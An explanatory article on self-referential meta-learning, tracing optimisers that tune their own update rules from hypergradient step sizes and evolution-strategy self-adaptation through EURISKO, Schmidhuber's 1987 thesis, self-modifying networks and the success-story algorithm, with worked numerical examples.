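# Self-referential meta-learning: optimisers that improve their own update rules

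## Update rules, meta-levels and the fixed rule at the top

Self-referential meta-learning is machine learning research on systems that improve the procedure by which they learn, including the part that does the improving. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis. Researchers have since tried it with evolving populations, neural networks that rewrite their own weights and, more recently, agents built on language models that edit their own code.

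Training a model means adjusting its numbers, called parameters, to improve a score. The score is often a loss, which measures error, so lower is better. An *update rule* is the formula or program that turns feedback, such as a gradient or a score, into a change to whatever is being trained. An *optimiser* is a procedure that applies an update rule repeatedly. In meta-learning, or learning to learn, a further procedure changes the update rule so that later training is faster or gives a better result. People usually write that further procedure by hand, and self-referential meta-learning is an attempt to do without the hand-written procedure.

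### One parameter and its step size

Take a model with a single parameter w and the loss w². The best value of w is zero. The gradient, which is the slope of the loss, equals 2w, and gradient descent, the standard update rule, subtracts the gradient times a step size α:

new w = w − α × 2w = (1 − 2α) × w

With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies w by 0.8, so w takes 21 steps to fall from 1 to below 0.01. With a step size of 0.3, each step multiplies w by 0.4, and the same fall takes 6 steps. A step size of 0.5 would bring w to zero in one step, and anything above 1 makes w grow. So a procedure that raised the step size from 0.1 to 0.3 would speed up learning without changing w directly.

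One such procedure comes from Baydin, Martínez Rubio and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, who rediscovered a method from 1998. They apply gradient descent to the step size itself. If two successive gradients point the same way, the last step was too short and the step size should rise; if they point in opposite ways, the last step overshot and it should fall. For one parameter the rule is

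new α = α + β × (current gradient × previous gradient)

where β is a second step size, the one for changing the first. Here is the example again from w = 1, with β at 0.05.

| Step | w with the step size fixed at 0.1 | Adjusted step size | w with the adjusted step size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
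| 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

Something similar happens on real problems. When Baydin and colleagues trained handwritten-digit classifiers with plain gradient descent, the adjusted step size rose from 0.001 to about 0.05 before it decayed, and training went better than with a fixed step size.

### Why another level does not finish the job

Someone still had to choose β. With β at 0.5 instead of 0.05, the run in the table goes wrong at the second step, where the step size jumps to 1.7 and w goes from 0.8 to −1.92. A rule for adjusting β would help, but Baydin and colleagues point out that this rule would need a fixed rate of its own, which might then get a rule too, "and so on arbitrarily".

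We can number the levels, starting with the solution, here w, at order 0. A *meta-parameter of order n* governs how the quantity one order below it changes, so α has order 1 and β has order 2. However many orders there are, the highest has none above it, so a person sets its value or its rule.

That need not be a great burden. In *Gradient Descent*, Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019) built the towers of optimisers that Baydin and colleagues had only imagined. Each optimiser adjusts the step size of the one below, and the values at the top are fixed. On handwritten digits, gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 reached 77.5% accuracy after one pass through the data. Adding a second level of gradient descent raised this to 88.4%, by which point the system had found a step size of 0.145. Plain gradient descent that used 0.145 from the start did slightly better, at 88.8%, because a system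 that learns its rule while using it takes its early steps with a poor rule.

Taller towers also worked with a wider range of starting step sizes. Each extra level widened the range by roughly a factor of ten, until the gain ran out at five or six levels. But the extra levels helped only when the starting step sizes were too small. Above 100, every tower did badly, so the choice at the top still mattered, though less than before. Chandra and colleagues suspect that violent early changes make the loss too noisy for any level to extract a useful signal.

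A step size is only a very small part of an update rule. A *learned optimiser* replaces the whole formula with a small neural network, whose trained weights determine how to turn gradients and other measurements into changes to a model. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2020) describes the two loops this requires. In *inner training*, the optimiser trains a model on some task. In *outer training*, another procedure, the *outer optimiser*, changes the learned optimiser's weights according to how well the inner training went. The run of inner steps used to judge the optimiser is called an *unroll*. Outer training takes a lot of compute because every outer step needs at least one unroll. Short unrolls reduce the compute but are risky, because the optimiser that looks best over a short run may not be the best over a full one.

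Meta-learning can replace a hand-written update rule with a learned one, but researchers still write the outer optimiser by hand. In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) object that meta-learning in general automates the design of learning algorithms but leaves researchers to design meta-learning algorithms instead.

### Methods that need only a score

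Gradients are not always available, particularly when the thing being trained is a program or an entire optimiser. Much of the work on self-reference therefore uses methods that need only a *fitness*, a score for comparing candidates.

The simplest update rule is *hill climbing*, which tries a change and keeps it only if the score rises. The changes come from a fixed scheme, typically random noise of a set size, so a hill climber improves its solutions but not its way of proposing them. For that reason, Kirsch and Schmidhuber use it as the baseline for their self-modifying network.

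A *genetic algorithm* keeps a population of candidates. In each generation, the fitter ones become parents. Their offspring combine parts of two parents (crossover) and carry small random changes (mutation). The rate and size of mutations are again numbers that someone must choose, or that the population could carry and evolve.

An *evolution strategy* (ES) samples candidates around a central point, scores them, and moves the centre towards the better ones. Many versions also adjust the spread of the samples. The original form, from 1965, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better, which is close to hill climbing. Modern versions take a weighted average over the whole sample. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) applied a modern version to language models with 7 billion parameters, using only 30 perturbed copies at each step. For much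 of the training, all 30 copies scored worse than the model they came from, so a hill climber would have rejected them all and stayed where it was. The ES kept improving the model because the copies' relative scores still carried information about which directions were good, and averaging cancelled much of the noise.

*Population-based training* (PBT) combines selection with ordinary training. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, train several models in parallel, each with its own step size and other settings. Every so often, PBT compares the models' scores, replaces the weights and settings of a lagging model with those of a better one, alters the copied settings slightly, and continues training. If ten copies of the w² example started with different step sizes, the step sizes would soon cluster around the values that shrank w fastest.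 Because the copying happens during training, PBT finds a schedule of settings, whereas a conventional search looks for one setting to use throughout.

### Ending the regress

Most practical systems stop at a fixed top rule. The towers of Chandra and colleagues give this some support, since the choice of top rule mattered less with each added level and the computation per step grew only in proportion to the tower's height. But a system with a fixed top rule cannot produce anything outside the form that people gave that rule. For example, a tower of step sizes can only produce well-tuned gradient descent.

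Another way is to let one rule act on itself. Lu, Towers and Foerster (2023), in *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution*, describe about the simplest possible version. Each candidate is a list of numbers, and in every generation each number grows by the value of the next one, plus noise. The last number has no successor, so in the ordinary version it changes by noise alone, while in the self-referential version it grows by its own value. Lu et al. warn that this exact form would suit few real problems. The equivalent in a neural network is a set of weights that computes both the network's outputs and the changes to those same weights, so that learning, learning to learn and all higher orders happen in the same weights.

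A system is *self-referential* in this strict sense if its update rule acts on itself. *Gödel Agent* (2024) presents a language-model agent of this type and compares it with two more familiar designs. A hand-designed agent follows a fixed policy, and a meta-learning agent changes its policy using a fixed learning algorithm. The self-referential agent changes both its policy and its learning algorithm.

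Self-application removes the level above, but the network still has to get a good initial update rule from somewhere. A network with random weights will make random changes to itself. If researchers tune the starting weights by gradient descent, a hand-written optimiser is again the top level.

This is why selection among self-made variants is appealing. Kirsch and Schmidhuber start from a random network, let it modify itself, keep the resulting versions, and give more running time to those that score well. Nobody prescribes how the weights should change. Versions that make good changes to themselves leave good successors, so selection can favour them. Whether this ends the regress is debatable, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether their scheme is a minimal meta-optimiser. It does seem to differ from a normal optimiser, because it determines only which solutions get to run, not how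 they change. Still, people wrote the fixed rule that allocates running time, so selection makes the hand-written part at the top much smaller but doesn't remove it.

### Three meanings of self-improvement

Learning alone does not count as self-improvement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, gives the example of Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which played better with experience while its learning algorithm stayed fixed. People use the term for at least three different achievements, and evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

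One approach is to use a finished optimiser to train a new one. Metz and colleagues did this in 2020 and compared it to the point at which a compiler, which translates source code into machine code, can compile itself. Training another optimiser is a demanding test of how general an optimiser is. But the first optimiser does not change while it trains the second, and the second is not guaranteed to be better.

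A different goal is for an optimiser to change itself while it runs, so that each improvement helps produce the next. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) pursued this with a population of optimisers that trained one another. It is harder to say whether a language-model agent is changing itself in this sense. Ren and colleagues count an agent as self-referential if it edits its own prompts, tools or control code, but also if it only generates the data that a separate training procedure uses to update its model. In the second case, the update rule can stay as people wrote it.

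The strongest claim is that the rate of improvement grows. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses the term "recursive gain" for a case where a system contributes to building its successor, and the successor then needs less effort for the next improvement of similar size, or gets a bigger improvement out of the same effort. On this definition, recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue down a line of successors. Faster progress in calendar time is weaker evidence, because more contributors and computing power can speed up progress even while each improvement takes more effort than the last.

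A system can change itself without any such acceleration. In the table above, w shrinks by a factor of 0.8, then 0.48, then 0.36, and then the gains in speed all but stop, because the gradients that increase the step size have become tiny. Even a better improver does not guarantee accelerating improvement. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement, reports a controlled comparison using MetaRSI-v1, an automated AI-research system. From the same starting point and with the same budget for the continued runs, a version with an updated improver gained 26.2 points over five rounds, while a version without the update gained 20.7. The updated improver was better by that measure, but the gain per round shrank in both versions. The matched budget did not cover updating the improver.

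Because the word covers so much, it helps to ask what people still fixed by hand in each system it is applied to. For the adjusted step size, they fixed the loss, the form of both rules, the value of β and the starting values of w and α. For population-based training, they fix the score, the size of the population, when a model may copy another and how copied settings vary. These fixed choices limit what a system can change about itself, so the step-size rule will never replace gradient descent with something better, however long it runs.

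## Before 1990: evolving mutation rates and genetic programming applied to itself

In the 1960s, students at the Technical University of Berlin, including Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, wanted to find good shapes for objects in an air flow without a theory of how the flow behaved. According to Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, they repeatedly changed all the variables of a physical model at once, mostly slightly and at random, measured the result, and kept each change unless it made things worse. In June 1964 this procedure beat two methods from numerical mathematics at adjusting a jointed plate in turbulent air.

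Hill climbing leaves open how large each change should be. Schwefel found in 1965 that a search could get stuck because every nearby setting was worse and the larger jumps it needed almost never came up. In his 1971 dissertation, Rechenberg analysed two idealised problems and found that good progress required keeping the mutation size at the right order of magnitude throughout the search. At the best size, roughly one mutation in five succeeded, which suggests enlarging mutations when more than a fifth succeed and shrinking them when fewer do. A person writes this rule, and it is not part of the evolving population, but Rechenberg also showed that a population could learn to adjust its mutation size without outside control.

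### A mutation size inside each candidate

In self-adaptation, each candidate carries a solution and its own mutation sizes, one for each number in the solution. To produce an offspring, the algorithm first mutates the mutation sizes, then uses the new sizes to mutate the solution. Selection depends only on the solution's score, but the sizes that produced a good solution survive with it.

Lecture slides from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, give the standard rule. For the i-th number x in a solution, with mutation size s:

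new sᵢ = sᵢ × exp(τ′ × A + τ × Bᵢ)

new xᵢ = xᵢ + new sᵢ × Cᵢ

A, B and C are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All the numbers in a candidate share the draw A, while each has its own B and C. The constants τ′ and τ determine how fast the sizes can change. In the slides, τ′ is proportional to 1/√(2n) and τ to 1/√(2√n), where n is how many numbers a candidate has, so sizes change by smaller factors in larger problems. The exponential keeps every size positive and makes doubling as likely as halving. This is called the log-normal rule because the logarithm of the multiplying factor follows a normal distribution. The rule usually includes a minimum size.

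The loss is again w², and the parent has w = 1 and a mutation size of 0.1. Because w is a single number, one draw can replace both A and B, and I set its constant to 0.5. Four offspring might look like this.

| Draw for the size | Draw for w | New mutation size | New w | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | −1.2 | 0.165 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| +1 | +1.2 | 0.165 | 1.20 | 1.43 |
| −1 | −1.2 | 0.061 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
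| −1 | +1.2 | 0.061 | 1.07 | 1.15 |

The larger mutation size produces both the best and the worst offspring. Only the best becomes a parent, so the mutation size rises to 0.165 without anyone measuring whether that is a good size.

Beyer and Schwefel warn against altering an offspring's solution before changing its mutation size, because its score would then reflect the old size rather than the one it carries.

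Near the optimum, large mutations become a handicap. Suppose the parent has reached w = 0.05 with a mutation size of 0.165. The same draws now produce four offspring, all worse than the parent. If the parent can survive, it is selected again and keeps its oversized mutations. If all parents are discarded, the offspring at w = −0.07 takes over, with a mutation size of 0.10. It is a slightly worse solution but has a more suitable mutation size. Partly for this reason, Schwefel introduced a version that discards all parents, although Beyer and Schwefel recall that contemporaries thought it absurd to throw away good solutions.

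Self-adaptation also needs a surplus of offspring. If one mutation in five succeeds, there should be at least five offspring for each parent. With fewer, selection favours small mutations, which succeed more often but achieve less each time. Schwefel had noticed that an earlier method, which bred one offspring at a time, tended to shrink its mutations even when that was inappropriate. Training learned optimisers on short unrolls carries a similar risk.

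Schwefel's group later let each candidate carry correlations between its mutations, so that the search could favour diagonal directions. For a problem with ten variables, each candidate then evolves ten mutation sizes and up to 45 correlations. Beyer and Schwefel report that this kind of learning works quite well but call it dangerous. The version that discards parents can diverge, and if selection is too strong and the population too small, the search tends to narrow to a few directions.

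This self-reference has only one level. The solution has order 0 and the mutation size has order 1. The constants τ′ and τ have order 2, are the same for every candidate and never change. A candidate can therefore inherit a better mutation size but not a better way of changing mutation sizes. Putting τ into the candidate would only require another constant to govern τ. The form of the rule is also fixed, so the population always makes new solutions by adding normally distributed noise. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, uses mutation rates in evolution strategies as his example of what falls short of true meta-learning.

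### EURISKO's heuristics about heuristics

A procedure is harder to alter than a mutation size, because most random changes to a program break it, while any positive number is a valid mutation size. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat approached this problem with EURISKO, a program that used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for interesting concepts and conjectures.

The journalist George Johnson describes a EURISKO concept as a box with labelled slots. In the fleet-design game that Lenat gave the program, one slot in the "Energy Gun" box identified the gun as both an offensive and a defensive weapon, and another pointed to a box with its firing range. Lenat kept the program's own parts in a similarly visible and editable form, so a heuristic could work on another heuristic much as it worked on a weapon, for example by filling a slot differently.

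Lenat (1983) reports EURISKO's results in eight domains, including naval fleets, number theory and three-dimensional chips. In two others, EURISKO discovered heuristics that help it discover heuristics, and invented new types of slot, which extend the language in which it describes everything else. So EURISKO could change the form of its methods, which an evolution strategy cannot do.

Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, acknowledges Lenat's result with EURISKO. But he objects that EURISKO and every other earlier system he knew of either left many essential parts unmodifiable or had no convincing way to assign credit across the whole system. Credit assignment means working out which earlier changes contributed to a later success. It is a serious difficulty for self-modifying systems, because a bad change to the learning procedure may do no visible harm until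 much later.

### The diploma thesis of 1987

Schmidhuber (1987) lists EURISKO among the sources for *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, the diploma thesis he submitted in Munich in May of that year. He starts from the claim that a few algorithms cannot capture the essence of learning. A learner needs many strategies, each suited to a particular context, and people cannot write them all because there are too many and their conditions of use are too intricate. The system should therefore learn its own methods of learning. It should treat every problem as at least two, one of finding a solution and one of getting better at finding solutions. He adds that a single meta-level would not be enough.

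He avoided an endless stack of levels by applying some initial strategies to themselves, so that they could evolve into more complicated and better suited ones. He wrote that the system must start with a representation of itself that lets it inspect and manipulate all of its relevant parts. It must also be under some evolutionary pressure, or nothing would drive it to organise itself to suit its environment.

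Both requirements are still good tests of a self-referential system. An evolution strategy meets the second and mostly fails the first, because a candidate contains its mutation sizes but not the rule that changes them. EURISKO came closer to meeting the first but, according to Schmidhuber's later account, did not fully meet it.

The thesis presents one approach that draws on symbolic programs such as EURISKO and CYRANO, and another that draws on neural networks, associative networks and genetic algorithms.

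### Genetic programming applied to itself

In 1986 Schmidhuber worked with his colleagues Dickmanns and Winklhofer on a genetic algorithm whose candidates were Prolog programs, an approach now called *genetic programming*. Its crossover and mutation operators change programs at random, regardless of what the programs are for. Schmidhuber recalls that he soon wanted something better than these "trivial" operators, which led to a scheme he called meta-evolution.

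In meta-evolution, a bottom pool contains programs that try to solve the task. A pool above it contains programs that modify those programs, in place of crossover and mutation. These modifiers are rewarded according to how well the programs below them perform. Since the modifiers are themselves programs, a further pool can modify them, and the hierarchy can grow without limit.

For example, if most good solutions to a task contain a loop, random crossover will often cut that loop in half. A modifying program that moved loops whole would produce more working offspring and so earn more reward. A program one pool higher might then produce many such modifying programs. In principle, the hierarchy can discover ways of varying programs that no person thought of, which adjusting a mutation rate cannot do.

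Each added pool multiplies the number of task runs needed. If it takes ten offspring to judge a program fairly, judging one modifying program takes ten runs on the task, judging a program in the next pool takes a hundred, and judging one in the pool above that takes a thousand. The rewards also become less informative, because a program three pools up affects the task only through a chain of other programs. However many pools there are, something must still change the programs in the top one.

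A later experiment, Edmonds's *Meta-Genetic Programming*, gives some idea of how such a scheme behaves. It evolved operators as trees of instructions for moving around inside two parent programs, cutting pieces out and grafting them in. Edmonds notes that a chain of populations must end either with a fixed set of operators or with a population that acts on itself. He chose a fixed set of ten hand-written operators, nine that cut and grafted and one that copied. These varied a population of 200 evolving operators, which in turn varied a population of 600 candidate solutions.

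The task was to decide whether the number of active inputs among four was even. In its best run, the evolving-operator version found a perfect solution after 36 generations and 1,050 minutes, while the best run of ordinary genetic programming took 93 generations and 2,380 minutes. The evolving-operator version's best run was therefore faster even with the extra time spent evaluating operators. But Edmonds made only six runs of each version on this one small problem, and the two versions used different selection schemes, so evolved operators may not account for the whole difference.

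Edmonds's first trials failed because the operators quickly destroyed the variety among the solutions. He had to remove some instructions from the operators' language by hand. He also found that most operators that changed anything made programs slightly worse on average, so operators that only copied their input had the best scores and took over the population. He reduced the copying operators' scores to stop this.

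Average improvement is a poor score for an operator, as ordinary crossover shows. In a separate test, operators equivalent to half of a standard crossover lowered fitness by about 2% on average but preserved variety well. Edmonds suggests that occasional sharp improvements may matter more than the average improvement. The reward for operators therefore needs as much design as the operators themselves, and in his system a person designed all of that reward.

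Edmonds left the self-acting version, in which the operators vary themselves, for future work. He thought a single population of operators was unlikely to be best at varying both solutions and operators, since the two jobs differ. This is a real objection to applying a rule to itself, because a method that improves solutions well may be poor at improving methods.

### SALMs, PSALMs and the problem of credit

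Schmidhuber had doubts about meta-evolution because its separate levels and meta-levels seemed unnatural to him. He looked for a language in which one set of programs could do the work of all the levels. This second approach in the thesis led to what he called self-referential associating learning mechanisms (SALMs) and a prototypical form of them, PSALMs. In 2020, he described PSALMs as systems for maximising payoff, which makes them a form of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards).

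Collapsing the levels into a single self-modifying system removes the need for something above the top pool, but it makes credit harder to assign, because each pool in meta-evolution has its own score. A change to the single system may help only by leading to a better change an hour later, which raises the reward an hour after that. By then the system has made hundreds of other changes, most of them useless.

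The keywords for Schmidhuber's thesis include the "bucket brigade", John Holland's method for assigning credit. Each rule that acts passes part of its strength to the rules that enabled it to act, so a reward at the end of a chain gradually reaches the rules at the start. Edmonds later suggested the same method for a population of operators that acts on itself. But Schmidhuber wrote in 1994 that his self-referential languages of 1987 had lacked a convincing global strategy for assigning credit.

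In 1987, Schmidhuber implemented a simple language that could refer to itself and extend itself, put pressure on it to organise itself, and reported a few results. He concedes that none of them shows a concrete case of self-reference. He says the computers of the time clearly had too little capacity to make meaningful self-reference likely to emerge in a reasonable time, and he describes the thesis as meant to inspire rather than to give practical guidance.

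The explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not test it. A faster computer would have allowed more self-modifications to be tried, but it would not have made it easier to tell which ones to keep. Given what Schmidhuber wrote in 1994, weak credit assignment may have been as big an obstacle as slow hardware.

### What Schmidhuber claimed for the thesis later

In his 2017 slides *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, Schmidhuber calls the thesis the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI". He contrasts it with the statistician I. J. Good's informal 1965 remarks about an intelligence explosion. According to the 2020 account, the thesis also contained a first kind of meta-reinforcement learning.

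This has some merit as a claim about design. Meta-evolution specifies what each pool contains, what it acts on and where its reward comes from, while Good's remarks specify none of these. EURISKO is a stronger challenge to the claim, because it was a working program and Lenat had already reported heuristics that helped to find heuristics. Schmidhuber's priority over Lenat depends on requiring that the system be able to change all of its relevant parts.

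But nobody had seen the 1987 design improve itself recursively, and it also falls short of the standard Schmidhuber set in 2020, when he defined true meta-learning as a learning algorithm written in a universal programming language, able to modify its own code in any computable way, inside a framework that keeps only useful modifications. By his own account, the self-referential languages of 1987 had no convincing framework of this kind. He supplied one in 1994 with what became the success-story algorithm, which undoes self-modifications that rewards do not justify.

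By then he had also become stricter about the word "self-referential". He refused to apply it to fixed learning algorithms that tune the parameters of other learning algorithms, because the extra level typically just postpones the credit assignment problem. In the January 1995 revision, he complained that the random mutation and crossover used in evolutionary methods are "dumb" search strategies that never adapt. Ordinary genetic programming, for example, uses the same crossover and mutation to produce its thousandth generation of programs as its first.

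## 1992 to 2003: networks and programs that rewrite themselves

In 1991 Schmidhuber published a system in which one neural network learned to change the weights of another. In 1992 he designed a network that could read and change all of its own weights while it ran. This network was recurrent, meaning that its units fed their outputs back into the network at the next time step. A network's weights are in effect its program, because they determine what it computes. Unlike random mutation, the gradient shows which way to change them.

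### A network with an address for every weight

Schmidhuber (1993), in *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*, makes four additions to an ordinary recurrent network:

1. Extra input units show the network its latest errors.
2. Every connection has a binary address.
3. To read a weight, a group of output units spells out an address. At the next step, a special input unit takes on the value of the weight at that address.
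4. To change a weight, another group of output units spells out an address, and one further output, Δ, sets the amount to add to the weight there.

In a network with 1,000 connections, each address has ten binary digits, so reading and writing need ten address units each. A separate output unit for every weight would not work, because each new unit adds weights of its own, so there would always be more weights than units.

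The two operations are:

value read = sum over all weights of g(d²) × weight

new weight = old weight + Δ × g(d²)

Here d is the distance between the address that the units spell out and the weight's own address. The function g equals 1 when d is zero and is close to 0 otherwise, so in practice each operation affects one weight. If the units spell out 101 and Δ is −0.1, the weight at address 101 might drop from 0.4 to 0.3 while the others stay the same. If that weight feeds into the units that spell out addresses, the change also affects which weights the network modifies later.

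With enough units and enough time steps per input, such a network could run any weight-changing algorithm that an ordinary computer with limited time and memory could. Changing the weights one at a time is slow, though, because a network with 1,000 connections needs 1,000 steps to adjust each of them once. Schmidhuber remarks that a design could change several weights in parallel, and the self-referential weight matrix of 2022 does this.

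The network still needs starting weights that make it change itself sensibly, and Schmidhuber proposed finding them by gradient descent. In inner training, the network processes a sequence of inputs and alters its own weights as it goes. In outer training, gradient descent adjusts the starting weights to reduce the total error over the sequence. The network's own changes need not resemble gradient descent, but outer training favours them only if they lower that error.

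This takes a lot of memory and computation. Each starting weight can influence every later weight, so the calculation has to track the effect of all n starting weights on all n current ones. With 1,000 connections there are a million such effects, and with a million connections there are a trillion. Storage grows with n² and computation per time step with n² log n. Schmidhuber also expected many local minima, which are settings that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere. The narrow peak of g probably makes this problem worse, because a slightly wrong address produces almost no gradient towards the right one.

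Gradient descent does the outer training, so the top level is still hand-written. Schmidhuber conceded that "there is no way of making everything adaptive", since something must always favour algorithms that lead to good evaluations. Training also discards the network's self-modified weights at the end of each sequence. He suggested testing those weights against the best so far and keeping them if they did better. This would be hill climbing in which the network generates its own changes, an idea close to the fitness monotonic execution of 2022.

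Neither this paper nor its companion reports experiments. In *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight Change*, Schmidhuber (1993) calls the design a thought experiment meant to show a theoretical possibility. The argument shows that suitable weights exist for a very wide range of learning algorithms, but not that gradient descent is likely to find them.

By 1994 Schmidhuber considered the network unsatisfactory, partly because of the local minima and the need to train it on sequences that could be repeated exactly. A learner that starts again with every sequence also cannot take its whole learning history into account, so his next design ran only once, without ever being reset.

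### Incremental self-improvement

In *incremental self-improvement*, the learner's memory contains numbered program cells, each with a probability for every possible instruction. The learner moves from cell to cell, draws an instruction at random according to these probabilities, and executes it. At first all instructions are equally likely, so its behaviour is random.

Most of the instructions do arithmetic, jump to another cell or act on the environment. A few change the probabilities in the table, and the system learns only through these. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a version in which one such instruction raises a chosen probability by 15% and rescales the others in that cell. No probability may fall below 0.001, so the learner can always try any instruction.

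The same table holds the probabilities of the learning instructions. A sequence of instructions can therefore make later learning more frequent, or direct it at different cells. Learning, learning to learn and any higher order of learning all consist of changes to this one table, and the design does not separate one order from the next.

Random instructions produce the early changes, so almost all of them will be useless. The learner needs a way to remove the useless ones, which is the credit assignment problem that Schmidhuber's 1987 designs left unsolved.

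### The success-story algorithm

The *success-story algorithm* evaluates each change by the reward per unit of time since it was made. Time the learner spends on learning or testing is included, so it lowers this rate. Before each change, the learner stores the old probabilities on a stack, a list from which it removes the newest entry first. At certain moments, the algorithm checks whether to keep the changes still in force.

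Suppose the surviving changes began at times t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₖ, from oldest to newest. The present time is t, and R(t) is the total reward so far. The criterion is:

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < … < (R(t) − R(tₖ))/(t − tₖ)

The average reward since the first change must exceed the average over the whole life, the average since the second must exceed the average since the first, and so on to the newest change. If the newest average is not higher than the one before it, the algorithm restores the probabilities from before the newest change and checks again. It needs to compare only the two newest averages each time, because the older changes have already passed the same comparison.

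For example, suppose a learner makes one surviving change at time 400, when its total reward is 20, and another at time 800, when the total is 70. It makes no further changes. Its total reward is 100 at time 1000 and 104 at time 1200.

| Average reward since | At time 1000 | At time 1200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of life | 100/1000 = 0.10 | 104/1200 = 0.087 |
| Change at time 400 | 80/600 = 0.133 | 84/800 = 0.105 |
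| Change at time 800 | 30/200 = 0.15 | 34/400 = 0.085 |

At time 1000 the averages rise from oldest to newest, so the algorithm keeps both changes. At time 1200 the newest average has fallen below the one before it, so the algorithm undoes the change made at time 800. It keeps the change from time 400 because 0.105 is still higher than 0.087. If the learner received no more reward, that change would last until time 2080, when both averages would have fallen to 0.05.

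An early change also gets credit for what later changes achieve. The average since time 400 includes the good period after time 800, so the algorithm can keep a change that brings no reward itself but leads to a better change. It can therefore favour changes that improve learning.

The algorithm can also undo the wrong change. The environment may have become harder at time 1000, or the change at time 400 may have had a delayed cost, but the algorithm undoes the newest change in either case, because it has only one history and no way to test what would have happened otherwise. Schmidhuber accepts that the learner never has proof that a change caused the later reward, and that a harmful change may survive for a while because later good ones hide its effect.

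Two changes may help together even though each does harm alone, and a check between them would undo the first. The learner can therefore postpone a check with a special instruction, whose probability it can also change. The time spent waiting still counts against it, and the minimum probabilities keep the expected delay finite.

People still write the rule that compares averages and restores old values, and the learner cannot alter it. They also choose the instructions and the source of reward. The criterion does not guarantee improvement, since a learner that never changes anything satisfies it. Schmidhuber and colleagues note that no algorithm, including theirs, can guarantee ever-increasing reward in every environment.

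### Experiments with the success-story algorithm

In the 1994 report, Schmidhuber tests incremental self-improvement on two small tasks. In one, the learner has 30 numbered variables and must set each one to its own number. It receives a point for each correct variable, and then all the variables return to zero. Over a million rounds, the learner scored 18.7 million of a possible 30 million points, compared with 1.4 million when the learning instructions were switched off.

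The other task is a maze on a nine-by-six grid. The learner took an average of 12,637 steps to reach the goal with its learning instructions switched off, but with them on, the average had fallen to 79.7 by the end. Its shortest path stayed at 83 steps for more than 5 million time steps, then improved six times within 2.4 million, ending at 32.

Both comparisons set a learner against a system that cannot learn, so they show that the self-modifications help, but not that learning to learn does. The bursts could have occurred because the learner had found a better way of learning, but they could equally have come from one lucky discovery that made several shorter paths easy to find. The records of surviving changes are more direct evidence. At one point in the writing task, 13 of the 167 changes in force altered the probabilities of learning instructions. These 13 had survived the reward test,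 but that does not show how much they had contributed.

The 1997 paper first tests the undoing rule with a conventional learner. Levin search tries programs in an order that favours probable, fast ones. In its adaptive version, the instructions of a successful program become more probable in later searches. Schmidhuber and colleagues gave these methods a maze with seven goals, each further from the start than the last. The task began with the four nearest goals and added one more every ten rounds, for 40 rounds in all.

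Plain Levin search needed about 39.4 million steps to find all the goals in each of the four sets once. Adaptive Levin search completed all 40 rounds in 1.82 million steps, and adding the success-story algorithm reduced this to 873,000. At the end, 996 changes to the probabilities were in effect without the algorithm and 63 with it. Both figures come from the best learning rate for each version. With the algorithm, adaptive search solved every task at all the rates tried from 0.01 to 0.95, but without it, large rates often made the search fail.

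The benefit came partly from undoing earlier changes. After finding the fifth goal, the search favoured the shortest program for that goal so strongly that it had trouble finding the sixth. As time passed without enough new reward, the algorithm undid some of the changes that had produced this preference. Jump instructions became more likely again, and the program for the sixth goal needed one. This is good evidence that it helps to undo changes that stop bringing reward. But the learning rule was fixed throughout, so the experiment does not test self-reference.

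In a further experiment, a self-modifying learner had to compute a series of functions, starting with x + y and x + y − z and ending with (x + y − z)⁸. It was given later functions gradually as it improved. After about 100 million trials it could compute the last function almost perfectly, with a program that calculates z − y, subtracts the result from x, and squares the answer three times. Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would need about 10¹⁷ trials, a billion times as many.

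Much of that advantage may come from the gradual sequence of tasks. Random search for the last function gets no reward for partial progress, whereas this learner had already collected rewards on easier functions that use parts of the same program. A fixed learning rule on the same sequence would have been a better comparison.

Early on, the learner greatly increased how often it used its learning instructions, and near the end, when little remained to learn, it used them less often again. Schmidhuber and colleagues compare this to Schwefel's self-adjusting mutation sizes, except that their learner could also direct its changes at particular cells. They add that it is hard to tell how far the system used self-modification to learn how to use self-modification. Of roughly 500,000 changes the system made to itself, about 200 remained at the end.

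In a larger test, two learners shared an environment of 600 by 500 pixels with obstacles. One had to fetch a key and open a door for the other, which then had to fetch a second key and open the way to the goal. They received a reward only when one of them reached the goal, which at first took about 300,000 cycles. After 130,000 trials, the average trial length across four simulations had fallen by a factor of 60. Several variants of Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, failed on this task.

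### From measured reward to proof

The success-story algorithm evaluates a change only after the learner has used it. Fully testing how a new program behaves over a lifetime would take up the learner's only lifetime. Schmidhuber says he was led to the *Gödel machine* because nothing guaranteed that the changes were the best available. The Gödel machine makes a change only after proving from a set of axioms that the change is worth making.

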